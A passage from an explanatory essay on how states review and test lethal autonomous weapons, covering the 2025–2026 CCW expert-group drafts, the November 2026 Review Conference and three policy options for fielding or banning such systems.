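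Governments have discussed common rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), deals with reviews and testing in a part called Box IV. Its main points are that states should:

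- conduct legal reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt these weapons, and share their practices voluntarily;
- review any later change that has a significant impact on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects;
- test the systems, including with realistic simulations, so that people understand what they can and cannot do.

Another part of the draft prohibits using a system if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. It also asks states to ensure that a system can't significantly change its mission parameters, including by learning in real time, without human intervention.

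Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants at an online consultation in January objected that the word "should" in Box IV reduced reviews, tests and training to recommendations when they ought to be obligations. Others regretted the loss of earlier language on predictability and reliability. In March, Stop Killer Robots urged states in *Box IV* (2026) to negotiate the whole text into binding law.

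The predictability language had returned by July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed a draft under which states would test systems in realistic and variable environments and ensure that their targeting functions were "adequately predictable and reliable". In early September, delegates argued over nearly all of those words. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records part of the debate.

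Some delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, had asked how predictable and reliable a system would have to be. Australia, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". A qualifier avoids an impossible demand for perfect prediction, but it lets each state set the threshold. Australia and Mexico also wanted the text to specify that simulations be realistic, and Mexico argued that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat. The United Kingdom replied that simulations might not always be necessary if a state could establish a weapon's performance in another way. It also preferred to require a review after updates with a "material" impact, a standard more familiar to weapons lawyers.

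The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a compromise on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he used "material" throughout because "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous. He had also found it difficult to require states to ensure that people understand a system, so the new text required them to ensure that a system *can be* understood. A state could meet that requirement with a good manual, even if no commander had read it. The chair kept the disputed terms on predictability and added an explanation of what they required.

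The experts adopted their final report by consensus (United Nations, 2026), and it seems to treat legal review more firmly than the December draft did. On the last day, Türkiye listed the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must". According to the United Nations record, its condition for accepting the paragraph was that "must" only reflects duties each state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, and on its reading the paragraph adds no duty for a state that had none before. Ukraine, by contrast, had argued earlier in the week that weapons review was an emerging international standard, pointing out that some states outside the Protocol review their weapons well, while some parties have no procedure at all.

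In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report understated the group's progress but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the conference works by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a decision.

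On 21 November the parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing IHL covers these weapons. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

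Until at least 2028, no new treaty from this forum is likely to bind any state, and each state will keep deciding for itself which autonomous weapons to field. It can choose one of three policies or combine them. Two of the three are prohibitions, and the ICRC wants both.

### Accepting residual risk

The policy in Directive 3000.09 is to field a weapon once there is sufficient confidence in it. Supporters of this policy can grant that no number of passed tests proves compliance (premise 5) and that no specification or model captures everything (premise 7). They reject premise 1 in its strict form, because IHL requires feasible care and good grounds, and no army has ever had a guarantee for its artillery or its soldiers.

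Refusing a weapon also endangers the troops it would have protected, and civilians too if the army uses something less accurate instead. Demanding certainty would leave the army with older weapons whose faults people have got used to.

The policy also assumes that test results predict well enough how a weapon will perform in the coming war. They did not for the M85 bomblet, which failed far more often in Lebanon than in any of its tests. Officials who want the weapon also decide what counts as "sufficient". Independent testers, a written assurance case and published standards would make their judgement more trustworthy, so the cuts to the Pentagon's test office matter more under this policy than they would under a ban.

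### Prohibiting systems nobody can predict

A state could instead refuse any system whose effects its users can't understand and predict, however well it does in tests. This policy relies mainly on premise 2, that nobody can list all the circumstances of use in advance. If reviewers could test every circumstance, they wouldn't need to know how the weapon works. Since they can't, they need a reason to believe that it will behave in untested situations as it did in tested ones, and an explanation of how it works can supply one. For example, engineers who know that a gun's radar measures speed can work out how the gun will respond to an aircraft they have never seen, but if they don't know which features a classifier uses to recognise a tank, they can only guess how it will respond to a tank under plastic sheeting.

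The policy also has a firm legal basis, because IHL already prohibits weapons whose effects an attacker can't limit as the law requires. The ICRC sees the draft rules on anticipating effects and on predictability as a way to implement that prohibition.

A weapon that is fully understood can perform worse than one that is not. Suppose a munition with simple, fully understood rules strikes one civilian vehicle in 50, while one with an opaque network strikes one in 5,000 across widely varied trials. A ban on opaque systems would favour the munition that kills a hundred times as many civilians in the tested conditions. Defenders of the ban can reply that a state should field neither, and that the opaque munition's error rate may rise sharply when conditions change. Their argument is most persuasive where the enemy can adapt. In a narrow setting, such as empty water with a verified monitor around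 the network, extensive testing may justify enough confidence without a full explanation of how the network works.

The prohibition's effect then depends on what counts as "adequately predictable". If the term means only that engineers have a good estimate of the error rate, the prohibition hardly differs from the policy of accepting residual risk. If it means that engineers can explain each output, the prohibition would exclude nearly every weapon that recognises targets with a neural network.

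### Prohibiting wider classes by treaty

The ICRC goes further and would prohibit some weapons however well a particular model performs. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature. An earlier draft in Geneva contained that restriction, and the ICRC asked the experts to restore it.

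The case for the ban on targeting people rests largely on premise 7, because no specification based on sensor readings captures who is a civilian, wounded or surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations. It supports the other restriction because the targets it allows are less likely to change status before the strike.

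Even if a careful state could review an anti-personnel system successfully, other states and armed groups may acquire the weapon, modify it or use it without any review. Police forces may also use it against crowds, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort. A national review can't prevent any of this because it covers only one state's planned use. A treaty might make such weapons rarer, and inspectors or journalists could recognise a banned type more easily than they could judge whether a secret review was thorough.

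Opponents can object that banning a whole class of weapons forbids lawful uses along with unlawful ones. A gun that fires at anyone who enters a fenced and clearly marked military zone might make fewer mistakes than a frightened sentry. The ICRC would presumably answer that someone could still enter to surrender, and that fences and warning signs did not protect civilians well enough from landmines.

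The vehicle-hunting munition would remain lawful under both proposals, because its target profile represents tanks and not people. The ICRC would have to rely on its other proposed limits to protect a tank crew who surrender just before the munition dives.

The major military powers may stay outside any treaty, as several did with landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty would still bind the states that joined, and might make it harder for the others to buy parts or to fight alongside members. But it could also leave members facing an enemy that uses weapons they have given up.
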